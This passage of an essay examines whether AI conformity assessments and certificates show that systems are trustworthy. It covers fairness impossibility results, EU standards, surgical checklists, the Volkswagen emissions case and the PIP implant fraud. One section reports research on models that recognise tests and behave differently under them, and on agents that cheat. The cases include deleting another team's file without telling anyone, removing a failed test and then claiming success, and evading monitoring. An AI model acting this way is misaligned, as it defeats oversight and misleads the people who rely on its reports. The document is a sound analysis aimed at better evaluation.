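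A tool that makes no false flags avoids the conflict in Chouldechova's equation, but not the one that Kleinberg and colleagues describe. Suppose the tax software wrongly flags nobody but misses 20% of true cases in each group. Of the 60 self-employed people it clears, 10 (about 17%) have understated their income, compared with 4 of the 84 employees it clears (about 5%), so a clean result is less reliable for self-employed people.

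Base rates may also be less fixed than the theorems suggest. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) models people who change their behaviour in response to how a system classifies them, which can change the base rates. The paper also notes that statistical criteria ignore context and so give little guidance on which trade-offs are acceptable.

These results don't rule out that one criterion is right, but it is hard to believe that the same one is right for every use. If a flag leads to a long tax investigation, honest people can fairly object to a higher risk of being flagged. If it leads to a free health check, a group can object more strongly to having its illnesses missed. Chouldechova thinks that statistical parity can suit hiring and admissions but is hard to justify for predicting reoffending, and stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not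 a statistical one. An assessor therefore has no single criterion of fairness to apply to every system. A certificate that calls the tax software fair is of little use unless it names the criterion, because each version passes one test that the other fails.

Drafters can avoid part of the problem by setting minimum standards instead of requiring equal rates. In both groups, the second version of the tax software catches at least 80% of true cases, wrongly flags at most 20% of honest people, and is right in at least 80% of its flags. These limits can all hold even though the base rates differ, because the theorems are about equal rates. They restrict how badly the software treats either group, but an honest self-employed person is still four times as likely as an honest employee to be wrongly flagged.

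### Adding more fairness criteria

Reporting several criteria is better than reporting one. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) warns that studies using a single measure can hide the trade-off that practitioners most need to see. It also cites a study of hiring data in which the usual measures seemed to show parity between groups, but audit-study data still showed a gap of about 10%.

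*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) argues that no finite number of criteria is enough to certify fairness. In its proof, each criterion compares the average of some quantity in two groups, such as the share of people a tool flags. Two groups can match on any finite number of averages and still differ. For example, two people earning €30,000 and €50,000 have the same average income as two people earning €10,000 and €70,000. Another criterion could compare how spread out the incomes are, but groups that also match on that may differ in some other way.

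Unlike the earlier results, this one holds even when the base rates are equal. Matsui Smola and Smola also show that removing every trace of group membership from the data doesn't solve the problem, because if the base rates differ, this also removes everything useful for prediction. They are more optimistic about approximate fairness because, under some standard assumptions, the largest difference that could remain shrinks as designers add well-chosen criteria.

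The theorem sets a very demanding standard because it counts any difference between the groups' data as a possible source of unfairness. Employees may claim more train fares than the self-employed, and some criterion would register this difference, but it doesn't necessarily wrong anyone. So although a finite list can't exclude every difference between groups, it might still cover all the differences that matter. The drafters would need an ethical argument to establish which differences matter.

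### What the first harmonised standard covers

In the EU, the drafters of harmonised standards do much of the work of making requirements precise. The European Commission asked for standards in ten areas, and fairness is not an area of its own, although the standard on datasets can deal with bias. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, the first harmonised standard, EN 18286:2026, sets out how organisations that provide AI systems in any sector should define, implement and maintain a quality management system. It mainly supports Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system.

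The standard that the announcement says "changes everything" consists of process criteria, which concern how a company works. For example, one might require the triage supplier to have a procedure for testing every update. A product criterion concerns what the product does, such as how many emergencies the tool misses. The supplier could follow an excellent procedure for reviewing its fairness tests and still approve a tool that ranks some patients too low, because nobody thought to compare patients by language.

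Process criteria are still useful. A test result applies to one version of the tool in one setting, but a supplier with good monitoring procedures might later notice that the hospital's new records software has started leaving the pulse field empty. Some requirements are also largely about process. To check accountability, an assessor has to find out who keeps the records and who answers complaints, which accuracy tests don't show.

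The legal effect of EN 18286 is narrower than the announcement might suggest. In its standardisation request of June 2025, the European Commission wrote that the presumption of conformity relates to Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, as far as the standards cover them. Those articles range from risk management to cybersecurity. On a literal reading, the presumption therefore doesn't cover Article 17, the article that EN 18286 mainly supports.

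Digital Policy Alert records that the Commission nevertheless cited the standard in the Official Journal through an implementing decision. The Commission therefore presumably expects the citation to help providers show that they meet Article 17. An annex should show which clauses of the standard correspond to which legal requirements. Even if the citation does help providers, the presumption of conformity covers only their quality management.

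### Thresholds for particular fields

Standards on accuracy and robustness will address the product more directly, but they can't set one miss rate that suits every AI system. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) explain in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that horizontal standards, which apply across sectors, can require a company to measure its system's errors, but the number of errors people can tolerate depends on the use. A miss rate that is acceptable for moderating online comments would be unacceptable for helping to diagnose patients. Similarly, the logs that suffice for a shop's chatbot would not be enough to investigate a police system.

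AI is also usually one part of a larger system. For example, the danger from software that predicts when a machine will break down depends on how operators interpret its warnings, whether false alarms lead them to ignore it, and how the maintenance schedule changes. A general standard can't anticipate all of these factors.

Bisconti and Galisai therefore propose that horizontal standards specify methods of testing and documentation, and that a profile for each sector add numerical requirements. A profile for clinical software might set the minimum share of sick patients that a triage tool must identify and the minimum share of healthy patients that it must clear, for a given range of base rates. It might also require calibrated confidence estimates across specified groups of patients. These requirements can avoid conflicting with the impossibility results because they set minimum rates without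 requiring the rates to be equal across groups.

Sector profiles would make the specification premise more plausible, since people who know emergency departments would choose the criteria for triage. But these experts would still have to make ethical choices. If a profile requires tools to catch 98% of emergencies, a supplier may comply by ranking more patients as urgent, which makes other patients wait longer. The right figure depends on how much harm the waiting does, how many nurses are on duty and how much risk the public should accept. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that where nobody yet knows the right threshold, standards could require suppliers to release a system in stages and watch for signs of harm.

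They also argue that standards are necessary despite these limits, because without them every provider would have to invent its own way of showing that its system is good enough, and every assessor would have to judge unfamiliar evidence. This seems right, since a hospital choosing between two triage tools is better off if both suppliers measure missed emergencies in the same way, even if the hospital disagrees with the official threshold.

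The drafters' choices deserve public scrutiny because they affect people who have no seat on the committee. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency about how the standards bodies develop AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). If the drafters published their reasons, outsiders could judge the separate arguments that Mittelstadt thinks each step needs.

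### Principles as starting points

One defence of general principles is that they are starting points, which institutions make precise over time, and that critics expect too much of them too soon. An article by the Prindle Institute (2022) attributes this defence to Elizabeth Seger, who argued that the practices Mittelstadt calls for need a starting point and that moral principles can provide one.

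Medicine's history supports this defence. The American Medical Association's first code, in 1847, was paternalistic and dealt only with professional conduct. As Mittelstadt recounts, respect for patients' own choices became more important later, and the modern code gives detailed guidance on many practices and technologies. It would have been a mistake to dismiss medical ethics in 1847 because its rules were incomplete, since most of it developed later. AI has moved faster in some ways, as the first harmonised standard came only seven years after the Expert Group's guidelines.

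Seger makes a more limited case in *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance* (2022). The paper concedes that the critics' objections quickly defeat the use of principles as a starting point, but argues that principles can also influence culture. They can encourage values and habits that make developers more willing to adopt specific rules and follow them well. This fits the meta-analysis that Mittelstadt cites, in which codes affected behaviour only where organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture. An engineer who cares about fairness may compare results for patients who speak different languages even if no criterion requires it. But an assessor who checks only the criteria won't find out whether the supplier employs such engineers.

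The concession about starting points may grant the critics too much, because institutions sometimes turn a principle into a usable number. US employment regulators did this with the four-fifths rule, which auditors of hiring software check. Employers and courts can apply the rule without first agreeing on a theory of fairness. Used as a warning sign, it can prompt an employer to look more closely at how it hires.

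*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* describes how the rule has since become a general convention in fairness research, including for uses far from hiring. A number that regulators chose for one purpose can therefore become a criterion for others without anyone making a new argument for it. Even in hiring, the rule is a poor test of whether an employer treats applicants as they deserve, since picking applicants at random usually satisfies it.

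More time also won't make conflicting fairness criteria compatible while base rates differ and predictions are imperfect. Institutions can choose a criterion, explain their choice and revise it when people show that it works badly. This is a good reason to keep working from the principles. But the specification premise is about the criteria assessors use now, and a hospital that buys a triage tool in 2026 gets no protection from a criterion added in 2040.

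## What a passed assessment is evidence of

A pass can be good evidence that a system is trustworthy without guaranteeing it. Doctors rely on blood tests that are sometimes wrong, which is sensible as long as they know roughly how often. A hospital considering buying the triage tool can treat the tool's pass the same way. How much the pass should raise the hospital's confidence depends largely on how often untrustworthy systems also pass.

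### A thousand systems

Suppose suppliers submit 1,000 AI systems for assessment, of which 700 are trustworthy. All 700 pass. So do 40% of the other 300, because of gaps in the list of requirements, in the criteria or in the testing. That puts 120 untrustworthy systems among the 820 that pass, so the probability that a system that passed is trustworthy is:

*700/(700 + 120) ≈ 0.85*

A buyer who chose at random from all 1,000 systems would get a trustworthy one 70% of the time. Choosing only from those that passed raises this to about 85%. A fail is much stronger evidence, since all 180 systems that failed are untrustworthy.

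Passing an assessment makes it more likely that a system is trustworthy but doesn't guarantee it, because the requirements are necessary but not sufficient, and some untrustworthy systems meet them. A fail does rule out trustworthiness, unless the assessors made a mistake, because every trustworthy system meets the requirements.

The same calculation is often easier with odds:

*odds after a pass = odds before × (pass rate of trustworthy systems ÷ pass rate of untrustworthy systems)*

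Before assessment, the odds that a system is trustworthy are 700 to 300, or about 2.3 to 1. All of the trustworthy systems pass, as do 40% of the untrustworthy ones, so a pass multiplies the odds by 2.5, to about 5.8 to 1, or 85%. For a pass to mean a 99% chance of trustworthiness, the assessors could pass only about 7 of the 300 untrustworthy systems.

How much a pass tells us also depends on how many systems were trustworthy to begin with. If only 100 of the 1,000 systems were trustworthy and the pass rates stayed the same, 360 untrustworthy systems would pass. A system that passed would then have a 22% chance of being trustworthy, though its certificate would look the same.

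A fail is weaker evidence that a system is untrustworthy if some requirements can be outweighed, as explainability perhaps can. Suppose 70 of the 700 trustworthy systems fail because nobody can explain their results. Then 250 systems fail, and 70 of them, or 28%, are trustworthy. A pass is still almost as strong evidence of trustworthiness as before, because 630 of the 750 systems that pass, or 84%, are trustworthy.

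Suppliers also learn what assessors look for. Suppose they prepare so well that 80% of the 300 untrustworthy systems pass instead of 40%. Then 940 systems pass, and the chance that a system that passed is trustworthy drops to about 74%, only slightly higher than for a system chosen at random.

This assumes that preparation changes nothing except the result. But a supplier may prepare by fixing the faults that the assessors would find, and some of the 120 extra systems may then deserve their pass:

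| How the 120 extra systems came to pass | Trustworthy systems among the 940 that pass | Chance that a system that passed is trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| None became trustworthy | 700 | 74% |
| Half became trustworthy | 760 | 81% |
| All became trustworthy | 820 | 87% |

The number of passes is the same in every row, so nobody can tell from the pass rate which row is true. To find out, someone has to check whether the people who use the systems are any better off.

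### Whether a checklist makes surgery safer

Almost nobody has been able to study this for AI, since the high-risk rules don't apply yet. Surgeons have a much longer record with the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist. The surgical team goes through its 19 items aloud at set points in an operation. For example, they confirm who the patient is, and they count the sponges before the patient leaves the operating room.

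Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, compared about 3,700 patients who had surgery before eight hospitals introduced the checklist with about 4,000 who had surgery afterwards. The hospitals were in eight cities, from Toronto and London to Ifakara in Tanzania. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and complications from 11% to 7%, according to the summary in Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World*. Those are relative falls of 47% and 36%.

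The result is striking, but it rests on fewer than 100 deaths. The study also had no comparison hospitals without the checklist, so anything else that changed during the year could have contributed. The staff knew researchers were recording their results, which may have made them more careful.

The results were very different in Ontario, where the use of checklists was mandatory. *Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared the three months before and after 101 hospitals adopted a checklist, with more than 100,000 operations in each period. Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Both changes were small enough to be due to chance.

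The checklist may have prevented some deaths. A fall of 0.06 percentage points, if it is real, would mean 60 fewer deaths in every 100,000 operations, which is well worth having. The 95% confidence interval for deaths runs from a 20% fall in the odds to a 3% rise, so the data are compatible with a modest benefit, but not with anything like the 47% fall in the eight hospitals.

One explanation is that many Ontario teams didn't really use the checklist. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health, who wrote the editorial that accompanied the study, doubted what the hospitals reported, and The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* takes its title from those doubts. If every hospital reports full compliance, we can't tell from the reports which teams stop to talk and which tick the boxes after the patient has gone. In the example of the 1,000 systems, this would be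 like an assessment that every system passes.

Another explanation is that the checklist worked in the eight hospitals because it came with a change in how people treated each other. Patient Safety Solutions points out that results there improved even though the teams didn't complete every item, which started a debate about whether the checklist or the new culture caused the improvement. Several researchers from the 2009 study later seemed to favour this explanation too. Berry, Edmondson and colleagues, in *Structured implementation of surgical safety checklists*, write that adoption across whole populations has had uneven results, and that surgical teams have to change their behaviour to use the checklist well. They built a twelve-part programme for hospitals in South Carolina, in which each hospital that volunteered set up a team of clinicians and executives to lead the work.

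Ontario also had less room for improvement, since its patients were already dying half as often as those in the eight hospitals, probably in part because they had different operations. Three months may also be too short to show an effect. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a 2024 review, describes a study of Scottish hospitals between 2000 and 2014 in which the checklist was associated with a 36.6% relative fall in deaths. Deaths among patients who didn't have surgery did not fall in the same way, so a general trend in Scottish medicine is a less likely cause. But the checklist was part of a national safety programme, so the fall can't be attributed to the checklist alone.

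The title of an earlier review of 25 studies, *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, is also its conclusion. In one American study it covers, infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, but deaths and the overall infection rate barely changed. When researchers look at many outcomes, one may improve by chance.

The surgical checklist probably helps teams that use it to talk to each other, and does little for those that only fill it in. Something similar may be true of the Expert Group's assessment list. One supplier's engineers might spend a month on the questions about fairness and discover that their triage tool fails patients who speak little of the local language. Another supplier might give the form to an intern. Both would hand the hospital a completed list. The surgical checklist should also be the easier case, because "count the sponges" is a much clearer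 instruction than "allow human oversight", and hospitals can count deaths more easily than anyone can count violations of autonomy.

### When the measure becomes the target

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it to control people. He was writing about monetary policy, but Goodhart's law is now a general warning that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. This happens in the example when the pass rate of untrustworthy systems rises from 40% to 80%.

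A test tends to lose most of its value as evidence when there is an easier way to pass it than having the quality it tests for. An optician can tell a lot from whether a customer can read the bottom line of the chart, but not if the customer has memorized it. A breath test for alcohol is better evidence, because the easiest way for a driver to pass it is to stay sober. For the triage tool, adding training data for the two or three groups that the assessors compare is much easier than making the tool fair to everyone.

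Volkswagen's diesel cars met American emissions limits in the laboratory. But when researchers at West Virginia University drove two of them on ordinary roads in 2013, one emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, and the other 5 to 20 times. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had installed software that recognised the official test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, since a car on laboratory rollers doesn't turn corners. The software ran the emission controls fully only during the test. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had it.

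The laboratory tests measured what they were meant to measure, and they would have been good evidence about a car that ran the same way everywhere. More of them would not have helped, because the cars would have passed those too. The researchers found the fault by measuring the cars in conditions that the software did not recognise as a test.

Volkswagen's engineers had to write code to detect emissions tests, but an AI model can learn during training to recognise when it is being tested, without anyone intending it.

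### Models that can tell a test from real use

Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, looked for it inside 15 language models, the largest about 260 times the size of the smallest. They trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal activity whether its prompt came from a test or from real use. The difference was clearer in larger models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all six models it covers separate the two kinds of prompt internally.

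For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models about them. Some questions were direct, such as whether the conversation was an evaluation, and others were indirect, such as whether the person asking seemed to already know what a good answer would look like.

Each model's score was how often it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random one from real use. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older models.

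These scores measure what models can do when asked. A model that can recognise a test may not consider unprompted whether it is being tested, and if it does, it may behave no differently. Li and colleagues regard their figures as an upper limit on spontaneous recognition, although this assumes that the models answer honestly. They also note that recognition can distort results in either direction. A model may behave well because it is being watched, or badly because it thinks the situation is a simulation in which nobody gets hurt.

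Some evidence suggests that AI models behave differently when told they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) describes an experiment with two Anthropic models in a test that tempts them to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made hardly any difference to the older Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment was a few days' work on one test, and peralice calls the results very tentative. But if they hold up, an assessor who announced the test would have missed about four-fifths of the cheating by Fable 5.2.

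Anthropic's own audits suggest that recognizing a test often affects what a model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company examined the internal activity of its model Claude Mythos 5.2 during simulated situations. In 43% of the transcripts, the company found signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. For three earlier models, the figure was between 32% and 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic didn't report whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. The objection is fair, because a buyer can't correct a test result without knowing which way it is wrong. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) does acknowledge as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

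### Passing by cheating

A model can also pass without recognising that it is being tested, by finding a shortcut to a good score. Researchers call this reward hacking. It is a particular problem with agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity tasks and audited each attempt for cheating. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the time but solved the task without cheating only 26.1% of the time. About 63% of passes were therefore honest solutions, compared with 85% in the invented example. Earlier audits of similar tests had found far less cheating, in 0.3% of logs in one case and 3.4% of successful attempts in another. The strictest instructions against cheating reduced it from 33.0% to 8.5% of attempts, although four models cheated more when told not to.

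Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, similarly found that all five leading models it put through cybersecurity tests took prohibited shortcuts, as The Next Web reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When asked about it afterwards, the models called it wrong less than half the time. The institute warns in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that the AI monitor it used to look for cheating may miss some of it, so the true rates may be higher. METR, an independent evaluator, found in August 2026 that agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test had mainly been trying to learn how it was scored, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

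The security company Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates for agents in December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each model goes through 25 scenarios with several repeats. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

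Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the rates for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon. The other figures appeared in InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
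| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The differences between models are so large that the table is useful to a buyer whatever its flaws. A company that needs an agent to work on shared files has good reason to avoid one that cheats in more than half of the scenarios. The low figures are harder to interpret. Fable 5.2 cheated in only 4.1% of runs, but peralice's experiment suggests it cheats less when told it is being tested, and it might also cheat less when it guesses this. On peralice's own benchmark, it cheated in about 10% of runs, and the next best model, Opus 5.5, in about 30%. In Gray Swan's results, the two models are level. These results may differ because of the scenarios, the graders' definitions of cheating, or how obvious it was that each scenario was a test.

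### How much better testing can restore

A defender of assessments could reply, largely correctly, that all this is an argument for better tests. An assessor can vary the tests, run them without warning, and continue them after the system is sold, much as food inspectors keep making surprise visits to restaurants. We can say roughly how much each of these changes helps.

Testing models without warning helps most when they behave differently if warned. In peralice's experiment, it revealed an extra 27 percentage points of cheating by Fable 5.2, but only 4 by Fable 5.1. The true figure for Fable 5.2 could be higher if the model sometimes recognised the test without being told.

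Variety helps if the new tests catch systems that the old ones missed. After suppliers have learned to prepare, 240 untrustworthy systems pass along with the 700 trustworthy ones, so a system that passes has a 74% chance of being trustworthy. If a further assessment with different tests catches half of the 240, the chance for a system that passes both goes back up to 85%. Another that catches half of the remaining 120 raises it to 92%. If new assessors use the same tests as before, they catch none of the 240, and the chance stays at 74% however many certificates the supplier has.

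Varying the tests also has a limited effect if some systems behave well whenever anyone tests them. If 40 of the 240 are like this, even a perfect series of tests leaves the chance at 700/740, or about 95%. To raise it further, someone has to make tests that are indistinguishable from real use or monitor the real use.

It is difficult to make tests that models can't distinguish from real use. Gray Swan keeps its test items out of training data by keeping them private, so models can't memorise the answers. But a model can recognise a test it has never seen, because tests tend to have a certain style. Researchers at OpenAI have proposed taking real conversations, removing the last reply and having the model under test write a new one. Li and colleagues tried this, replacing up to nine messages at the end of each conversation. The models' judgments of whether a conversation was a test still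 depended on which company's model had taken part in the original, so such tests can still contain clues. Li and colleagues recommend using real conversations with models from the same family as the one being tested.

Watching real use avoids the problem, as long as the system can't detect which sessions somebody will review. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions in which agents wrote software. The agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2% of them and evaded monitoring in about 2%. One agent removed a test that it had failed to convert to a new format, then reported that it had converted the tests.

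A reviewer doesn't need thousands of sessions to discover a fault that common. If it occurs independently in 2% of sessions, the chance that a random sample of *n* sessions contains at least one case is:

*1 − 0.98ⁿ*

If a fault occurs once in 50 sessions, a reviewer has an 18% chance of seeing it in 10 sessions and a 95% chance in 150. For a fault that occurs once in 10,000 sessions, the reviewer would need about 30,000 for the same 95% chance. Monitoring is therefore strong evidence only about common faults, and in a medical tool a rare fault may be the one that kills somebody. Monitoring also finds faults only after people have been exposed to them. The hospital would learn about the triage tool's missed emergencies only if somebody followed up the patients it had ranked as not urgent.

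Somebody also has to act on what the monitoring finds. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents, some of which could see their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 34% cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw. So assessors who test each agent separately may greatly underestimate how often agents cheat, and rejecting a cheat may not stop it from spreading if other agents can still see it.

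All of these calculations need the share of untrustworthy systems that pass, which certificates don't usually give. Assessors could estimate it by mixing triage tools with known faults, such as one that ranks asthma patients too low, into the ordinary submissions without telling the staff. If 20 out of 50 faulty tools passed, the hospital would know that a pass multiplies the odds that a tool is trustworthy by about 2.5 at most. The estimate would cover only the kinds of fault that someone had thought to plant, so the true share that pass could be higher.

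## Who does the checking and who answers for mistakes

Few assessors would agree to have faulty triage tools hidden among the submissions they test. Missing one would embarrass them, and the suppliers who pay them want their tools to pass. A hospital therefore needs another way to judge whether an assessor's certificate is reliable.

The verification premise is that whatever passes the assessment meets the criteria. For this to be even usually true, an assessor of the triage tool needs access to the relevant evidence, including records of what happened to patients as well as the supplier's manual. She needs to be competent enough to recognise a fault and independent enough to report it, even though the supplier would rather she didn't. She should also face a penalty if she carelessly passes a bad tool, because otherwise a careless assessment costs less than a careful one and sells just as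 well.

The hospital usually can't check any of this from the certificate, so after being unsure whether to rely on the supplier, it now has to decide whether to rely on the assessor.

### Approved implants with the wrong silicone

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold silicone breast implants around the world. In about 2000 its managers began filling some of them with industrial silicone, which was much cheaper than the medical gel that safety standards required. According to Verbruggen and van Leeuwen's *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*, PIP hid this by keeping its purchases of industrial gel out of its books and falsifying invoices to make it look as if it had bought the expected amount of medical gel. By the time French authorities uncovered the fraud in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants. Several health agencies advised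 women to have them removed, because early studies found that they ruptured more often than other implants.

EU law required PIP to involve a notified body in assessing its products. A notified body is an organisation that a member state considers competent to assess certain products and has reported to the European Commission as such. Manufacturers could choose their notified body, and PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company.

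TÜV had to examine PIP's quality system (its written procedures for designing, making and inspecting implants), review the implants' design on paper, and check periodically that PIP followed the approved system. It visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017). It announced every visit in advance and never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants inspected. TÜV later argued that its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, not to test implants, according to DW's *German TÜV 'not at fault' for faulty implants* (2015).

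Testing the implants would probably have exposed the fraud, because PIP used the two kinds of gel at random. Suppose a quarter of the implants contained industrial silicone. If TÜV had picked ten at random and sent them to a laboratory, the chance of finding at least one bad implant would have been:

*1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.94*

TÜV would have had to choose what to examine itself, without warning PIP, and it had the legal power to do so. The law allowed notified bodies to make unannounced visits, carry out tests and demand any information they could justify asking for. It also required them to be independent and to employ people with enough scientific knowledge. On paper, TÜV had most of what an assessor needs, but it did not use the access it had.

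The case matters for AI because EN 18286, the first harmonised standard for the AI Act, covers quality management, which was also the focus of TÜV's visits to PIP. Under the medical device rules, notified bodies had to presume that a quality system was adequate if it followed the harmonised standards. But a company with an excellent written procedure for buying medical gel can still buy a different material.

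### What the certifier owed the patients

PIP went bankrupt in 2010, so the women instead tried suing its insurer, their surgeons and clinics, national health authorities and TÜV.

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She claimed €40,000 from TÜV, arguing that if it had looked at PIP's delivery notes and invoices, it would have discovered that PIP was using the wrong silicone. Germany's highest civil court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what EU law required of a notified body.

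The judges answered that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. But it had to act with "all due diligence", and if it had evidence that a device might break the rules, it had to take every step necessary to meet its obligations. They also held that notified bodies are involved to protect the people who use the devices. National law would determine whether those people could claim damages from a careless notified body.

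An assessor that must act on evidence, but has no general duty to look for it in the product, is safest if it doesn't look very hard. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen think a certifier is very unlikely to discover a fraud like PIP's through announced visits alone, and wonder how TÜV could have learned of it except from public sources. In their view, certification isn't designed to detect fraud and works largely because most companies are willing to follow the rules. If so, certificates are most reliable for those companies, which need checking least.

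In June 2017 the German court rejected Schmitt's claim, because nothing she had submitted showed that TÜV knew or should have known about the silicone before she received her implants. In France, a court in Toulon held TÜV liable to about 1,600 women in 2013. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed this in 2015, but France's highest civil court then quashed the reversal. In a separate case in February 2021, the Aix court became the first appeal court to hold TÜV liable, according to its press release (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, 2021).

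DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports that the judges in that case thought TÜV should have noticed an "obvious discrepancy" between the amount of gel PIP had bought from its only authorised supplier and the number of implants it had made. This is hard to reconcile with the account in which PIP falsified its invoices to match, unless the falsified papers were inconsistent. Either way, TÜV could have asked the supplier how much gel it had sold to PIP.

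Three months later, a Paris appeal court also found TÜV negligent in a case brought by 2,700 women (Reuters, *French court orders damages for victims of PIP breast implant scandal*, 2021). In 2023 the Aix court awarded 13 women between €7,000 and just over €37,000 each, according to their lawyers (Reuters, *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims*, 2023).

TÜV eventually faced a penalty, but it took more than a decade, and whether a woman could collect compensation depended partly on the country where she sued. EU legislators also changed the rules with the 2017 medical devices regulation, which requires notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years.

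### How large a penalty has to be

In the PIP case, thousands of victims could show that their implants contained the wrong material. Most failures of AI systems will be harder to trace, so assessors will less often have to pay compensation for missing them.

Suppose a surprise inspection costs an assessor €10,000. One client in 200 is cheating, an inspection catches half of the cheats, and courts make the assessor pay for half of the frauds it misses. An inspection then saves the assessor from having to pay damages in one case out of 800:

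*1/200 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/800*

An assessor who cares only about money will inspect if the damages would exceed 800 × €10,000, or €8 million. In February 2021, judges awarded €3,000 to each of more than 13,000 women, for a total of more than €39 million, well above that threshold. At the same rate, damages for the 1,600 women in the first Toulon case would total €4.8 million, too little to make the assessor inspect.

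The real threshold is probably higher than in the example. Manufacturers who choose their own assessor may leave one that makes surprise visits for one that doesn't, and the lost fees add to the cost of being strict. Liability insurance, which EU law required notified bodies to have, provides money for victims but also reduces the penalty for the assessor, unless the insurer charges careless assessors more. However, an assessor with a good reputation may lose much more than the damages if a scandal ruins that reputation.

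### New York's law on hiring software

Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, made New York City the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains that an employer may use an automated employment decision tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year, and that the employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

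The auditor mainly calculates impact ratios. If a tool advances 50 out of 100 men and 40 out of 100 women, the selection rates are 50% and 40%, and the impact ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, which just satisfies the four-fifths rule. However, the law sets no minimum. An employer whose software has an impact ratio of 0.3 for women complies with the law by publishing that number, although the employer may be breaking other discrimination laws. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues point out in *Auditing the Audits* (2025) that news reports nevertheless described the law as making companies prove that their software "isn't sexist or racist".

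In the autumn of 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices, spending up to half an hour on each. Wright and colleagues (2024) report in *Null Compliance* that only 18 employers had published an audit and 13 a notice, including 11 that had published both. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 had an audit and 12 a notice.

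Nobody can tell whether the roughly 95% of employers with missing reports were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same software, and only one would need an audit. Employers decide for themselves whether their use is covered, and of the 26 that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" when a missing report doesn't show whether an employer has broken the law or isn't covered by it.

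Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. Those clients may have been acting on legal advice. Fines for not publishing come to at most $547,500 a year, assuming one violation a day, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help the plaintiff in a discrimination lawsuit that costs much more.

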